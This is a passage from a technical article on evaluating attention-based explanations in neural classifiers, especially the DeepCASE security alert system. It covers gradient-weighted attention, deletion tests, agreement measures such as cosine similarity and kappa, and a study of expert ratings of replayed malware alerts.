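Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, corrected for the lengths of the vectors. The output of a head at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the vector at position $j$ after the head has transformed it. They measure the contribution of position $j$ by the length $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$ instead of by $\alpha_{ij}$ alone. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.3, which is less than a weight of 0.3 on a vector of length 2.

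Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's large weights on the separator marker had puzzled earlier researchers, because changing them hardly affected its predictions. The vectors at these markers are short, and they tend to be shortest where the weight is largest (rank correlation −0.69), so the two effects largely cancel. BERT also reduces the influence of common words through short vectors. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length and only 0.06 with attention weight.

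This solves a puzzle, but a vector's length doesn't measure its direction. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel each other, and a long vector can point in a direction that has no effect on the label.

### Multiplying attention by gradients

Gradients take account of direction, because they measure the effect on the output itself. For a whole transformer, Eggen and colleagues average the products of attention weights and gradients over all heads and layers, using a formula from Barkan and colleagues:

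$$M = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\ell h} \circ \max(0, G^{\ell h})$$

Here $A^{\ell h}$ contains the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, $G^{\ell h}$ contains the gradients of the chosen class's score with respect to those weights, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The maximum discards weights that count against the class.

They tested the scores on BERT classifiers for film reviews and news articles. For each text, they masked the top 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and calculated a score from the fall in the model's output for the class. A higher score means the method found more influential tokens. SHAP, the standard method in the comparison, estimates Shapley values by masking many combinations of words.

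| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| The same attention multiplied by gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

The classification token is an extra position whose final vector BERT uses to choose the label. Raw attention clearly beats a random order, so it carries some information, but gradients improve it a lot. In the opposite test, where the model sees only the top tokens, SHAP did as well as the gradient method or better. The gradient method needs much less computation, because SHAP has to run the model many times for each text.

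Eggen and colleagues present it as a way to build attention into Shapley values. But in this version, the value of a group of tokens is just the sum of their scores. A given token adds the same amount to any group, so its Shapley value is its original score up to scale, as they acknowledge. A version that scored interactions between pairs of tokens did worse, with 0.166, 0.125 and 0.102 on the three datasets. The improvement therefore comes from the gradients, not from game theory.

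They also added attention to concept explanations, which estimate how strongly an idea such as "stripes" affects an image classifier. A simple classifier learns the direction in the hidden states that separates striped images from others. The method then measures how much the score for "zebra" would change if each patch's hidden state moved in that direction, and weights the patches by attention. The concept most closely related to the class usually dominated in the later layers, which seems reasonable. But nobody knows the correct concept scores for such a network, so the experiment can't show that attention made the scores more accurate.

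*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) compared explanation methods on hospital records, which are closer to event sequences. Gradient-weighted attention consistently gave the most faithful explanations and was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. Adding attention layers to recurrent models did not reduce their accuracy, so designers may be able to use gradient-weighted attention without switching to a transformer.

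Some researchers apply integrated gradients to the attention weights themselves, starting from a state with no attention. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) objects that this state is rarely neutral in a transformer, because other heads and the residual connections still carry information. The calculated contributions may then not add up to the change they are supposed to explain.

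### Training a network to explain

The corrections described so far use fixed formulas. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) instead trained a small network, ExpNet, to convert attention into importance scores. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 numbers from BERT's last layer, which are the attention weights to and from the classification token in each of the 12 heads. In the training texts, people marked the words that justify the label for one task, and a language model marked them for the other two.

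Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third, using F1-scores for agreement with human markings:

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Grammar (CoLA) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best of 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

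Random choice beat all 12 existing methods on the grammar task, so ExpNet's advantage over those methods is less impressive on that task. The existing methods had to mark a fixed number of tokens in every text, which was 15 for the grammar task, while ExpNet could vary the number. In a comparison of rankings, which avoids this difference, ExpNet came first only on film reviews.

The bigger problem is that ExpNet learns to predict which words people would mark, so a good score shows agreement with people but doesn't establish which words BERT used. Its training also excludes BERT's mistakes, where a user most needs to know what went wrong. If BERT relied on an accidental feature of the data, ExpNet could mark sensible words instead, much like the invented program that learned to explain alerts from analysts' notes.

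### Deletion and insertion tests

Most claims that one of these methods is more faithful than another rest on deletion and insertion tests. In a deletion test, software removes inputs from the most to the least important and records the model's confidence after each removal. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a lower area is better. Suppose removing three alerts one by one lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The area is 0.37. If removing them in the reverse order lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the area is 0.63, so the first ranking is better. An insertion test starts with an empty input and restores the most important parts first, so a higher area is better.

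The main fault of both tests is that they produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on. When half the words in a review are removed, the model's confidence may fall because the input is strange, even if the missing words were unimportant.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, showed how much the result can depend on what replaces the missing parts. Their data are medical images: 1,022 breast MRI scans, of which they used 116 for testing a transformer that looks for lesions. They deleted patches by making them black, by using the lowest brightness in the scan, or by attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore the patch entirely. These are some of the deletion scores:

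| Order of deletion | Black | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Attention times gradients (Grad-SAM) | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM, which weights hidden features by gradients | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best method was barely better than a random order. The "black" value lay outside the range of any real scan and probably disrupted the model so much that the order hardly mattered. The same methods were clearly better than random with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues consider masking the most principled choice, though a scan with most patches missing is still unlike the training data.

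They also found that some comparisons are unfair because gradients explain a particular class, while raw attention is the same for every class. When they averaged the gradient explanations over all classes, the score for rollout with gradients worsened from 0.336 to 0.409, close to the scores for last-layer attention (0.407) and ordinary rollout (0.413). Gradients may therefore have done better in other experiments, including those of Eggen and colleagues, partly because they are specific to a class. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the exact ranking of methods may not hold for better models, but the problems with the test probably will.

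Another weakness is that the tests use only the order of the scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that this penalises methods that spread importance over many words, because a little noise can then change the order. The seven almost equal weights in DeepCASE's ten-alert example would have this problem.

### Tests on system logs

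He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk*, tested attention in four programs that detect faults from computer logs. One of them, NeuralLog, is a transformer, and the other three use attention with recurrent networks. The researchers first checked how often the event with the most attention was the root cause of the fault. They then removed that event and checked whether the program became less confident in the detection, which would indicate that the event had supported it. They also built a transformer, FaithLog, and trained it to do well on both checks.

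| Dataset | Root cause first, existing programs | Root cause first, FaithLog | Support, existing programs | Support, FaithLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL (supercomputer) | 32–44% | 70% | 55–82% | 89% |
| Thunderbird (supercomputer) | 7–17% | 34% | 40–71% | 83% |
| System A (industrial) | 44–52% | 58% | 48–76% | 83% |

An engineer who started with the most attended event on Thunderbird would usually start in the wrong place. But this tests whether attention is useful to the engineer, not whether it is faithful to the program. A program can correctly detect a fault from a later symptom, and its attention may faithfully reflect that.

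The removal test addresses faithfulness more directly, but its results are hard to interpret. He and colleagues write that a rise in confidence after removal indicates support, yet they train FaithLog so that its confidence falls. The training rule makes more sense, because removing evidence of a fault should weaken the detection. If the measurements followed the written definition, high support rates would be a bad sign. He and colleagues also didn't remove random events for comparison, and they counted changes of any size.

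FaithLog's approach is still interesting because it changes the classifier instead of correcting the display. If training makes a model depend on the events it attends to, its attention becomes a better explanation. FaithLog's support rates are weaker evidence of this than they appear, because its training used almost the same test.

Designers can also avoid attention. *NLLog* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) converts log lines into short sentences, averages the sentence vectors with weights based on word rarity, and classifies the average with decision trees. It then ranks the sentences with a version of SHAP for trees, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds per session. The ranking is approximate because the software must convert scores for parts of the vector into scores for sentences. But one event can't change another's importance through a hidden summary, as it can in DeepCASE.

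### Which corrections suit DeepCASE

DeepCASE doesn't need rollout or flow to trace attention back to the input, because it has one attention layer, applied directly to the alerts, with no residual connection around it. It also has only one set of attention weights, so there are no heads to compare.

Correcting for vector length changes nothing at first, because every one-hot vector has a length of 1. The correction becomes useful in the event decoder, where a display could correct for small learned weights by multiplying each total $v_k$ by the length of its column in $W$ and showing the result, $v_k \lVert W_k \rVert$.

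The gradient-weighted display suggested earlier would help more, because it also covers the ReLU and the layers after it. For the alert that occurred, with predicted probability $y$, it would show

$$v_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial v_k}$$

for each type, including negative values. This would also make the explanation specific to that alert without searching for new weights, as the attention query does. The objection about a neutral starting point is weaker here too, since setting all the totals to zero really does remove the context from the event decoder.

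None of these formulas would detect the port scan from the earlier example, so the software would still need a deletion test that recomputes the attention weights. The choice of replacement for the deleted alert also matters, because DeepCASE puts "no context" placeholders only at the start of a sequence, and one in the middle would be new to the network. The software could instead shift the older alerts along to close the gap, then fill the first position with the next older alert from the past day, or with a placeholder if there is none. The resulting context would have a familiar form, although the combination of alerts may still be unusual.

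Deletion also works for the risk label, which gradients can't explain because it comes from the nearest cluster. The software would delete an alert from the context, repeat every step including the attention query, and record whether the label changes or DeepCASE rejects the alert being classified.

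## How to score an explanation against expert ratings

A deletion test shows what a classifier's output depended on, but an analyst also wants to know whether the highlighted alerts are the ones worth investigating. Researchers can check this by asking experts to rate the same alerts and comparing the ratings with the attention totals. The result is usually a single number that depends heavily on how they collected the ratings and which formula they used.

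### Collecting the ratings

Teuwen and colleagues had a SOC expert rate each earlier alert from 0 to 1, using only the sequence of alert messages that DeepCASE received. An analyst at work would also look at the network traffic or find out who uses the machine, and might dismiss an alert because of information the model didn't have. The restriction makes the comparison fairer, although experts still draw on their experience of similar attacks.

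The instructions should also specify what an alert has to be relevant to. In the earlier example, the alert about disabled antivirus software could deserve a 0 as a predictor of the next alert but a 1 as a sign of risk. The phrase "relevant to the investigated alert" allows either interpretation, so two careful experts could disagree just because they answered different questions.

Experts should not see the attention weights until they have finished rating. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that arguments written by language models changed people's ratings of how plausible an answer was. An expert who sees a weight of 97% beside beaconing will probably look for a reason to agree. It makes sense to hide DeepCASE's risk label too.

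The choice of cases limits what we can conclude from the ratings. Teuwen and colleagues had experts rate only the contexts of "Incident" alerts, because the full dataset was too large. Those are the most important cases, but explanations beside "Non-Incident" labels need checking too. A random sample of a few hundred harmless alerts would cover them with moderate effort. The sample should also include alerts that DeepCASE labelled wrongly, since its explanations may be worse there.

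DeepCASE's explanation is a vector with a total for each type of alert, so the researchers have to add up the expert's ratings by type too. Four logins rated 1 each give a total of 4 for that type. An expert who considers the repeats redundant might rate the first login 1 and the others 0, for a total of 1. The instructions should cover how to rate repeated alerts, because this can change the score considerably.

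### Cosine similarity

Teuwen and colleagues compare the two vectors by cosine similarity. If $v$ contains the attention totals and $r$ the expert's totals, it is

$$\cos(v, r) = \frac{\sum_k v_k r_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k r_k^2}}$$

The numerator is large when the same types have high totals in both vectors, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Neither vector has negative entries, so the result ranges from 0 (no type has a positive total in both) to 1 (the totals are in the same proportions).

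In the ten-alert example from van Ede and colleagues, beaconing has a total of 0.9669, the mining-pool logins have 0.0190, and the other three types have at most 0.0050 each. The vector of these five totals has a length of 0.9671. If an expert gives each beaconing alert a 1 and everything else a 0, the score is 0.9669 / 0.9671 = 0.9998.

Another expert might consider beaconing and the logins equally important as types. There are three beaconing alerts and four logins, so ratings of 1 and 0.75 give both types a total of 3. The score is then

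$$\frac{3 \times 0.9669 + 3 \times 0.0190}{0.9671 \times \sqrt{3^2 + 3^2}} = 0.72$$

The table compares these scores with the uniform-attention baseline, whose totals are 0.4 for the logins, 0.3 for beaconing and 0.1 for each of the other types.

| Expert's ratings | DeepCASE's attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Beaconing 1 | 0.9998 | 0.57 |
| Beaconing 1, logins 0.75 (equal totals) | 0.72 | 0.94 |
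| Beaconing 1, logins 1 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Logins 1, BitCoinMiner 1 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

An explanation that ignores the model and gives all ten alerts equal weight would score 0.94 with the same expert, compared with 0.72 for DeepCASE. The expert considers seven of the ten alerts relevant, so equal weights put 70% of the total on those seven, while DeepCASE gives the logins only 2%. Any evaluation should therefore also report the score of this equal-weight baseline for the same contexts.

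The last row describes the expert who suspects a cryptocurrency miner. The score is close to 0 whether the expert gives all five alerts a rating of 1 or gives the two types equal totals.

### Cases where cosine similarity misleads

If a context contains only one type of alert, the score is always 1, unless the expert rates everything 0. With ten beaconing alerts, for example, both vectors have a single positive entry, so they point in the same direction however the expert and the network distribute their ratings and weights among the alerts. Such contexts should be counted separately because their scores can't show whether the explanation is correct. Many scores of exactly 1 are a good reason to check for them.

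Placeholders can hide the same problem. Suppose a context has one beaconing alert and nine "no context" placeholders, and DeepCASE puts half its attention on the alert and half on the placeholders. The score is 0.71 if the comparison includes the placeholders and the expert rates them 0, but 1 if the comparison excludes them.

Cosine similarity also ignores scale. One expert might rate beaconing 1 and a login 0.5, while another rates them 0.02 and 0.01. The first thinks the beaconing alert is clear evidence and the second thinks both alerts are nearly worthless, but their ratings have a cosine similarity of 1.

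If the second expert rounds the ratings down to 0, the score is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. Some software returns 0 here, which would count as complete disagreement. Leaving these contexts out would remove the cases where DeepCASE has to spread its attention over irrelevant alerts from the evaluation. It would be better to ask the expert first whether any earlier alert is relevant, and report how often the answer is no.

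### How well random ratings score

A cosine similarity of 0.75 can come from pure chance. Suppose two people rate $d$ types of alert by drawing every rating evenly from 0 to 1, without looking at the alerts. Call their ratings $a_k$ and $b_k$. Each has a mean of 1/2, and the two are independent, so the average product approaches 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 as the number of types grows. The average square approaches

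$$\int_0^1 x^2\,dx = \frac{1}{3}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the cosine by $d$ then gives

$$\cos(a, b) \to \frac{1/4}{\sqrt{1/3}\,\sqrt{1/3}} = \frac{3}{4}$$

Peng, Gui and Wu (2024), in *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect*, proved a general version for numbers drawn evenly between $s$ and $t$:

$$\cos(a, b) \to \frac{3}{4}\left(1 + \frac{st}{s^2 + st + t^2}\right)$$

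If two raters choose ratings at random but never go below 0.5, for example, the similarity between their ratings approaches 0.96. With random ratings between −1 and 1, it approaches 0. The high chance level therefore comes from the lack of negative ratings.

DeepCASE's vectors have hundreds of entries, but only the types present in the context affect the similarity, because the others are 0 in both vectors. With two types, random totals have an average similarity of about 0.84. Repeated alerts raise the average further. If two people rate each alert in the ten-alert example at random and add up the ratings by type, both will usually have high totals for the logins and beaconing, and their similarity will average about 0.89.

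The similarity expected by chance is much lower when the vectors are sparse or peaked. If two raters each pick one of five types at random and rate the rest 0, they pick the same type a fifth of the time, so their average similarity is 0.2. In the example, DeepCASE's attention is almost all on beaconing, and random ratings score roughly 0.55 against it.

No single chance level fits a whole dataset. Researchers can estimate the chance level by shuffling each expert's ratings among the alerts in the same context, adding them up again and recalculating the score many times. Shuffling preserves each rater's habits, such as giving mostly zeros. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) develops a similar idea for people who mark passages of text. It also notes that scores not corrected for chance tend to bunch together, which makes two methods hard to tell apart.

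A simple correction for chance is to subtract the chance level from the score and divide the result by 1 minus the chance level. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.60 if the chance level is 0.75, but 0.88 if it is 0.20.

### Other ways to compare the vectors

Different measures can rank the same explanations differently. The table shows the results of six measures for the expert who gave beaconing and the logins equal totals. For the two distances, the expert's totals are divided by their sum so that they add up to 1.

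| Measure | Best value | DeepCASE's attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Overlap of the top two types | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Precision–recall area | 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| L1 distance | 0 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

**Rank correlation** compares only the order of the types. It is useful when experts can put the alerts in a meaningful order but use the scale from 0 to 1 differently. It works badly when they give many equal ratings. In this example, ties in the expert's ratings limit every explanation's score to at most 0.60 by the formula used earlier. Rank correlation also gives tiny differences in attention, such as 0.0048 against 0.0043, as much influence as the gap between beaconing and everything else.

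**Top-k overlap** counts how many of the *k* highest types in one vector are also among the *k* highest in the other. It suits an analyst who will only look at the first few alerts. DeepCASE's attention gets a perfect score here because the logins rank second, even though their total is only 0.0190. Interpreting the score requires knowing *k* and the chance level. With five types, a random pair would include 0.8 of the expert's two types on average.

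Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Alerts raised by Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied this kind of measure to cases where the correct answer was known. They inserted noise into one attribute of a network connection, such as its protocol, and checked how high several explanation methods ranked that attribute. Its mean rank was 7.8 with a random order and 1.39 with their best method.

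Several explanations can be correct. The statement "1 + 1 = 0" becomes true if we change the 0 to a 2, or the plus to a minus. In network data, a status code of 200 and the status message "OK" carry the same information, so a method that picks either one has found the right cause. Allowing for correlated attributes makes the scoring fairer to the methods, but it also makes guessing look better. With this change, the best method's mean rank improved to 1.02 and the random order's to 1.85.

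Scoring against expert ratings can also undervalue a useful explanation when two events always occur together. If an attack always triggers both a packed-executable alert and a self-signed certificate alert, an expert might mark only the first while the network attends only to the second. The cosine similarity between the ratings and the attention weights would be 0, although the analyst could trace either alert to the same download.

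**Comparisons with words that people have marked** are common in research on text. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for a label. The texts range from sentence pairs of about 16 tokens to medical articles of nearly 5,000. ERASER uses three measures of agreement with these markings. Two require the explanation to select specific words, while the third accepts a score for every word.

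Token F1 combines precision, the share of selected words that people marked, with recall, the share of marked words that the explanation selected. The same calculation works for alerts. If an alert counts as marked when the expert rated it at least 0.5, the three beaconing alerts and the four logins are marked. If the software highlights only the three beaconing alerts, precision is 1, recall is 3/7 and F1 is 0.60. If it highlights the seven alerts with the most attention, it includes five of the seven marked alerts, and F1 rises to 0.71. The measure is easy to understand and suits a display that highlights a fixed number of alerts, but someone has to choose that number.

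Intersection-over-union is the number of items in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Highlighting the three beaconing alerts gives 3/7, or 0.43. ERASER counts a passage as a match only if this ratio exceeds 0.5, then calculates an F1-score from the matches. This avoids penalizing an explanation for one extra word, though the threshold is arbitrary.

The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) does not require a cutoff. The software lowers a threshold through all the scores, records precision and recall at each step, and calculates the area under the curve. In the table, DeepCASE has a higher AUPRC than equal weights because the three alerts it gives the most attention are all relevant. Cosine similarity favoured equal weights because DeepCASE gives the logins so little attention.

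*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) prefers AUPRC because people usually mark only a few words in a text, so an explanation that selects nothing would score well on accuracy, the share of words labeled correctly. A similar problem arises when an attack is hidden among many harmless alerts. AUPRC still requires reducing the expert's ratings to yes or no, and its chance level depends on the share of items marked.

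Two measures can also rank explanations in opposite orders on real data. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, compared hate-speech classifiers trained with people's markings. One version scored 0.745 on AUPRC but only 0.141 on intersection-over-union F1. Another scored 0.435 and 0.498 on the same measures. A researcher who reported only one measure could have concluded that either version matched people better. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports AUPRC, intersection-over-union, and precision, recall and F1 at five cutoffs from 10% to 50% of the words, so readers can see such conflicts.

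**L1 distance** is the best measure of whether a difference would matter to DeepCASE's clustering, because DeepCASE uses the same distance. The table's distance of 0.96 means that the expert's vector and DeepCASE's have 48% of their total on different types. DeepCASE would treat the two vectors as very different contexts at its original limit of 0.1, but as neighbours at the limit of 1.0 that Teuwen and colleagues used for their most heavily filtered data.

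**Jensen–Shannon divergence** also compares the proportions. It stays finite when a proportion is zero, and it suits ratings in which experts divide 100 points among the alerts. Muscato and colleagues use it to compare distributions of labels because it has a fixed range and gives the same result whichever distribution comes first. Its values are harder to explain to an analyst than a percentage of attention on different types. As with the L1 distance, converting the ratings to proportions removes their scale.

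For DeepCASE, the overlap of the top few types is probably closest to what analysts need, since it measures how often the display would direct them to the right alerts. Cosine similarity is a reasonable addition if reported with the baseline and the chance level.

### Agreement between experts

Researchers can't expect an explanation to match one expert's ratings much better than another expert's ratings would. So a second expert should rate some of the same contexts independently, and researchers can score the two experts against each other with the same formula. Teuwen and colleagues did this for a random 11% of their contexts.

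If two experts' ratings have an average similarity of 0.80 and the model's attention has an average similarity of 0.78 with one expert's ratings, these scores give little reason to consider the model worse than a human rater. But they don't show that the model is right, because its attention could match that expert on easy contexts and miss everything on the hard ones, where the experts also disagree. Comparing the scores for each context is more informative, and the comparison should use only the contexts that both experts rated.

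Agreement between people also needs a correction for chance. For yes-or-no judgements, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two experts each mark 10% of all alerts as relevant. Even if they choose at random, they will agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the alerts, mostly because both leave them unmarked. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

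The guide describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and above 0.8 as strong. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that these conventions vary between fields and that F1-scores have no such standard scale. Cosine similarity between attention vectors has no standard scale either, so calling 0.75 or 0.8 "high agreement" requires comparing it with the similarity expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is more suitable for ratings between 0 and 1. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends it partly because it can handle continuous ratings and missing ones, so it still works when the second expert rates only part of the data.

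*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) suggests reporting the intraclass correlation and the mean absolute error for continuous ratings. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. The mean absolute error is the average gap between two raters' scores. If one expert rates two alerts 0.9 and 0.5 and another rates them 0.45 and 0.25, the cosine similarity of their ratings is 1, but the mean absolute error is 0.35.

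Experience with text suggests that agreement between annotators depends a lot on the task. For six of the ERASER datasets, DeYoung and colleagues report kappas between 0.62 and 0.85. Three of these values are probably too high because they compare individual annotators with a majority vote that includes their own marks. Doctors marked the evidence in the medical articles. DeYoung and colleagues expected them to agree because of their expertise, but did not check this by having a second doctor mark the same articles.

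Mihaila reports an alpha of 0.84 for film reviews, where a few words such as "excellent" determine the label, 0.64 for grammar and 0.46 for hate speech. For film reviews and grammar, people checked words that a language model had already marked, which may have raised their agreement. Muscato and colleagues report 0.49 for the same hate-speech dataset and 0.62 for a Portuguese one that two experts marked.

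*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* reports low agreement between annotators on most datasets, but the annotators had only three texts per dataset in common, far too few for a precise estimate. A small sample of security contexts also gives an imprecise estimate of agreement.

When experts disagree, researchers must decide what to compare the model with. Teuwen and colleagues kept the first expert's ratings as the standard. A majority vote would discard alerts that only a minority considered relevant. Muscato and colleagues also tried "soft" markings, which record how much support each word received. With three experts, an alert that one of them marks would count as about 0.33. Soft markings seem better for security contexts with more than one reasonable interpretation, but they require several experts to rate every context, which is expensive.

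High agreement also does not prove the experts are right. Two analysts from the same SOC have probably learned the same procedures and could share a mistaken habit. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* describes agreement as evidence that the rating process is reliable, and reliability as necessary but not sufficient for good ratings.

### Many alerts from one attack

Alerts from the same attack are not independent evidence. If a machine raises twelve alerts in quick succession, the contexts of the last two share nine of their ten alerts. The expert and the network will probably treat them alike, so one good or bad explanation can appear dozens of times.

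The 616 rated alerts in the data of Teuwen and colleagues come from only ten attacks, an average of about 62 each. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of alerts per attack and $\rho$ the correlation between scores within an attack. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the 616 alerts would be worth about 20 independent ones. The formula assumes attacks of equal size, so with uneven attacks the number would be lower still.

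A single attack that produces many alerts can also dominate the average. Suppose one attack produces 300 alerts that each score 1, and the other nine produce a total of 316 alerts that each score 0.2. The mean over all alerts is 0.59. Averaging within each attack first gives 0.28, which better indicates how the explanations would perform on a new attack. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole attacks at random and recalculating the result. The second expert's sample should also include alerts from every attack, because a random sample of alerts could come mostly from the largest one.

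Retraining the network and scoring the same contexts again shows how much the explanations vary between runs. It does not add new attacks, so five runs on 616 alerts are not equivalent to 3,080 rated alerts.

Even a carefully weighted mean can hide how much the explanations vary in quality. An average of 0.5 could mean that every explanation is mediocre, or that half are perfect and half are useless. The second case is more dangerous, because analysts would learn from the good explanations to trust the bad ones. Teuwen and colleagues therefore plot the cumulative distribution, which shows the share of explanations below each score. The plot would be easier to interpret with a second curve for equal weights and a third for shuffled ratings.

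### Testing faithfulness as well

A high cosine similarity shows that the explanation agrees with the expert, but the calculation doesn't use the classifier's output. If DeepCASE changed every label while its attention stayed the same, the score would be the same. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta et al., 2019) found that people consider misleading attention maps believable.

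The ERASER results show how far agreement with people and faithfulness to the model can diverge, even when no one is trying to mislead. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, gradients and LIME on all seven ERASER datasets. Attention matched people's markings best on five of them by AUPRC. But on all seven, deleting the words with the most attention lowered the model's confidence less than deleting the words ranked highest by either gradients or LIME. The table shows four of the datasets.

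| Dataset | Agreement, attention | Agreement, LIME | Fall in confidence, attention | Fall in confidence, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.036 | 0.213 |
| Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.080 | 0.223 |

In the classifier for yes-or-no questions, attention was far better than LIME at finding the passages that people had marked, but removing the most attended words barely affected the classifier's confidence. The classifier also answered badly, with an F1-score of 0.47, so it may have found the evidence without learning how to use it. An analyst who saw only the highlighted passages could not detect this.

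For DeepCASE, the extra test is to run the deletion test described earlier on the same contexts that the experts rated. If an expert marks only beaconing, the explanation in the ten-alert example scores 0.9998. But if deleting all three beaconing alerts does not change the label, the score is no evidence that the label depended on them.

The test also helps interpret low scores. The expert who suspects a cryptocurrency miner gives the same explanation 0.02. If deleting the beaconing alerts changes the label and deleting the logins and BitCoinMiner does not, the display was accurate and the classifier did not use evidence that the expert considers decisive. The engineers would then need to fix the classifier, because changing the display to satisfy the expert would hide the problem.

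Researchers could also plant a cause, as Lanvin and colleagues did. To recreate the example of the outdated update server, they could add that alert to every attack in a copy of the training data, retrain DeepCASE, and then delete the alert to confirm that the labels now depend on it. A faithful explanation would put a large share of its attention on that alert, even if the experts rated it low.

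## What security experts found when they rated DeepCASE

Teuwen and colleagues presented the first expert ratings of DeepCASE's explanations at a security workshop in 2025. About half of the explanations came close to an expert's own ratings, but nearly a third were far off when DeepCASE worked on unfiltered alerts. Agreement rose when the researchers switched off noisy detection rules. A second expert often disagreed with the first, which makes it hard to say how good the explanations are.

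Security researchers seldom run such tests. Teuwen and colleagues cite a review by Nadeem and colleagues, who found user studies in only 14% of the work they examined on explainable machine learning for security. The ratings grew partly out of a master's project by Baggen, the second author, whose thesis, *DeepDIVE*, Eindhoven University of Technology lists under November 2024. In March 2026, the university listed no follow-up study by Teuwen or Baggen.

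### Attacks replayed into a real network

The alerts came from an educational institution with about 1,300 machines, including personal devices. Over five weeks in the spring of 2022, the detection tool Suricata raised 24.5 million alerts there from 489 rules. None of these alerts belonged to a real incident, so Teuwen and colleagues replayed recordings of ten successful attacks, which raised another 616 alerts.

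The attacks came from an earlier experiment by Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *Give Me Structure*. They took recordings of malware infections from a public archive and changed the internal addresses to unused ones in the monitored network, so each infected machine looked like a new device to the detection tool.

A replayed attack may differ from live traffic in ways unrelated to the attack, as in the invented example of the outdated update server. Teuwen and colleagues compared all 616 alerts with their recordings and found none that the replay had caused. This is a fairly strong check, because DeepCASE's only input is the alerts. The choice of attacks is a bigger limitation. All ten are malware infections, so the ratings don't cover other threats, such as an employee misusing a legitimate account.

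### Four versions of the same data

SOCs often switch off detection rules that raise too many false alerts, which is called ruleset tuning. Teuwen and colleagues imitated this by deleting the alerts of such rules after the fact. For the lightly and moderately filtered versions of the data, they used filters the SOC had written. For the heavily filtered version, they took rules the SOC had switched off for a single machine and switched them off for all machines.

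They measured label imbalance with a ratio that runs from 0 for classes of equal size towards 1 for extremely unequal ones. With two classes and $r$ harmless alerts for every incident alert, their formula reduces to

$$\text{IR} = 1 - \frac{2}{r + 1/r}$$

The ratio fell only slightly, from 0.99995 for the unfiltered data to about 0.98 for the heavily filtered data, while $r$ fell from tens of thousands to about 130.

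Filtering alone removed 99.6% of the harmless alerts and practically none of the 616 incident alerts, so it would save a SOC's analysts a lot of reading. But ten attacks are too few to show that the filters are safe, because a rule that didn't help detect these attacks could be the only one that detects a different attack.

### What DeepCASE did with the incident alerts

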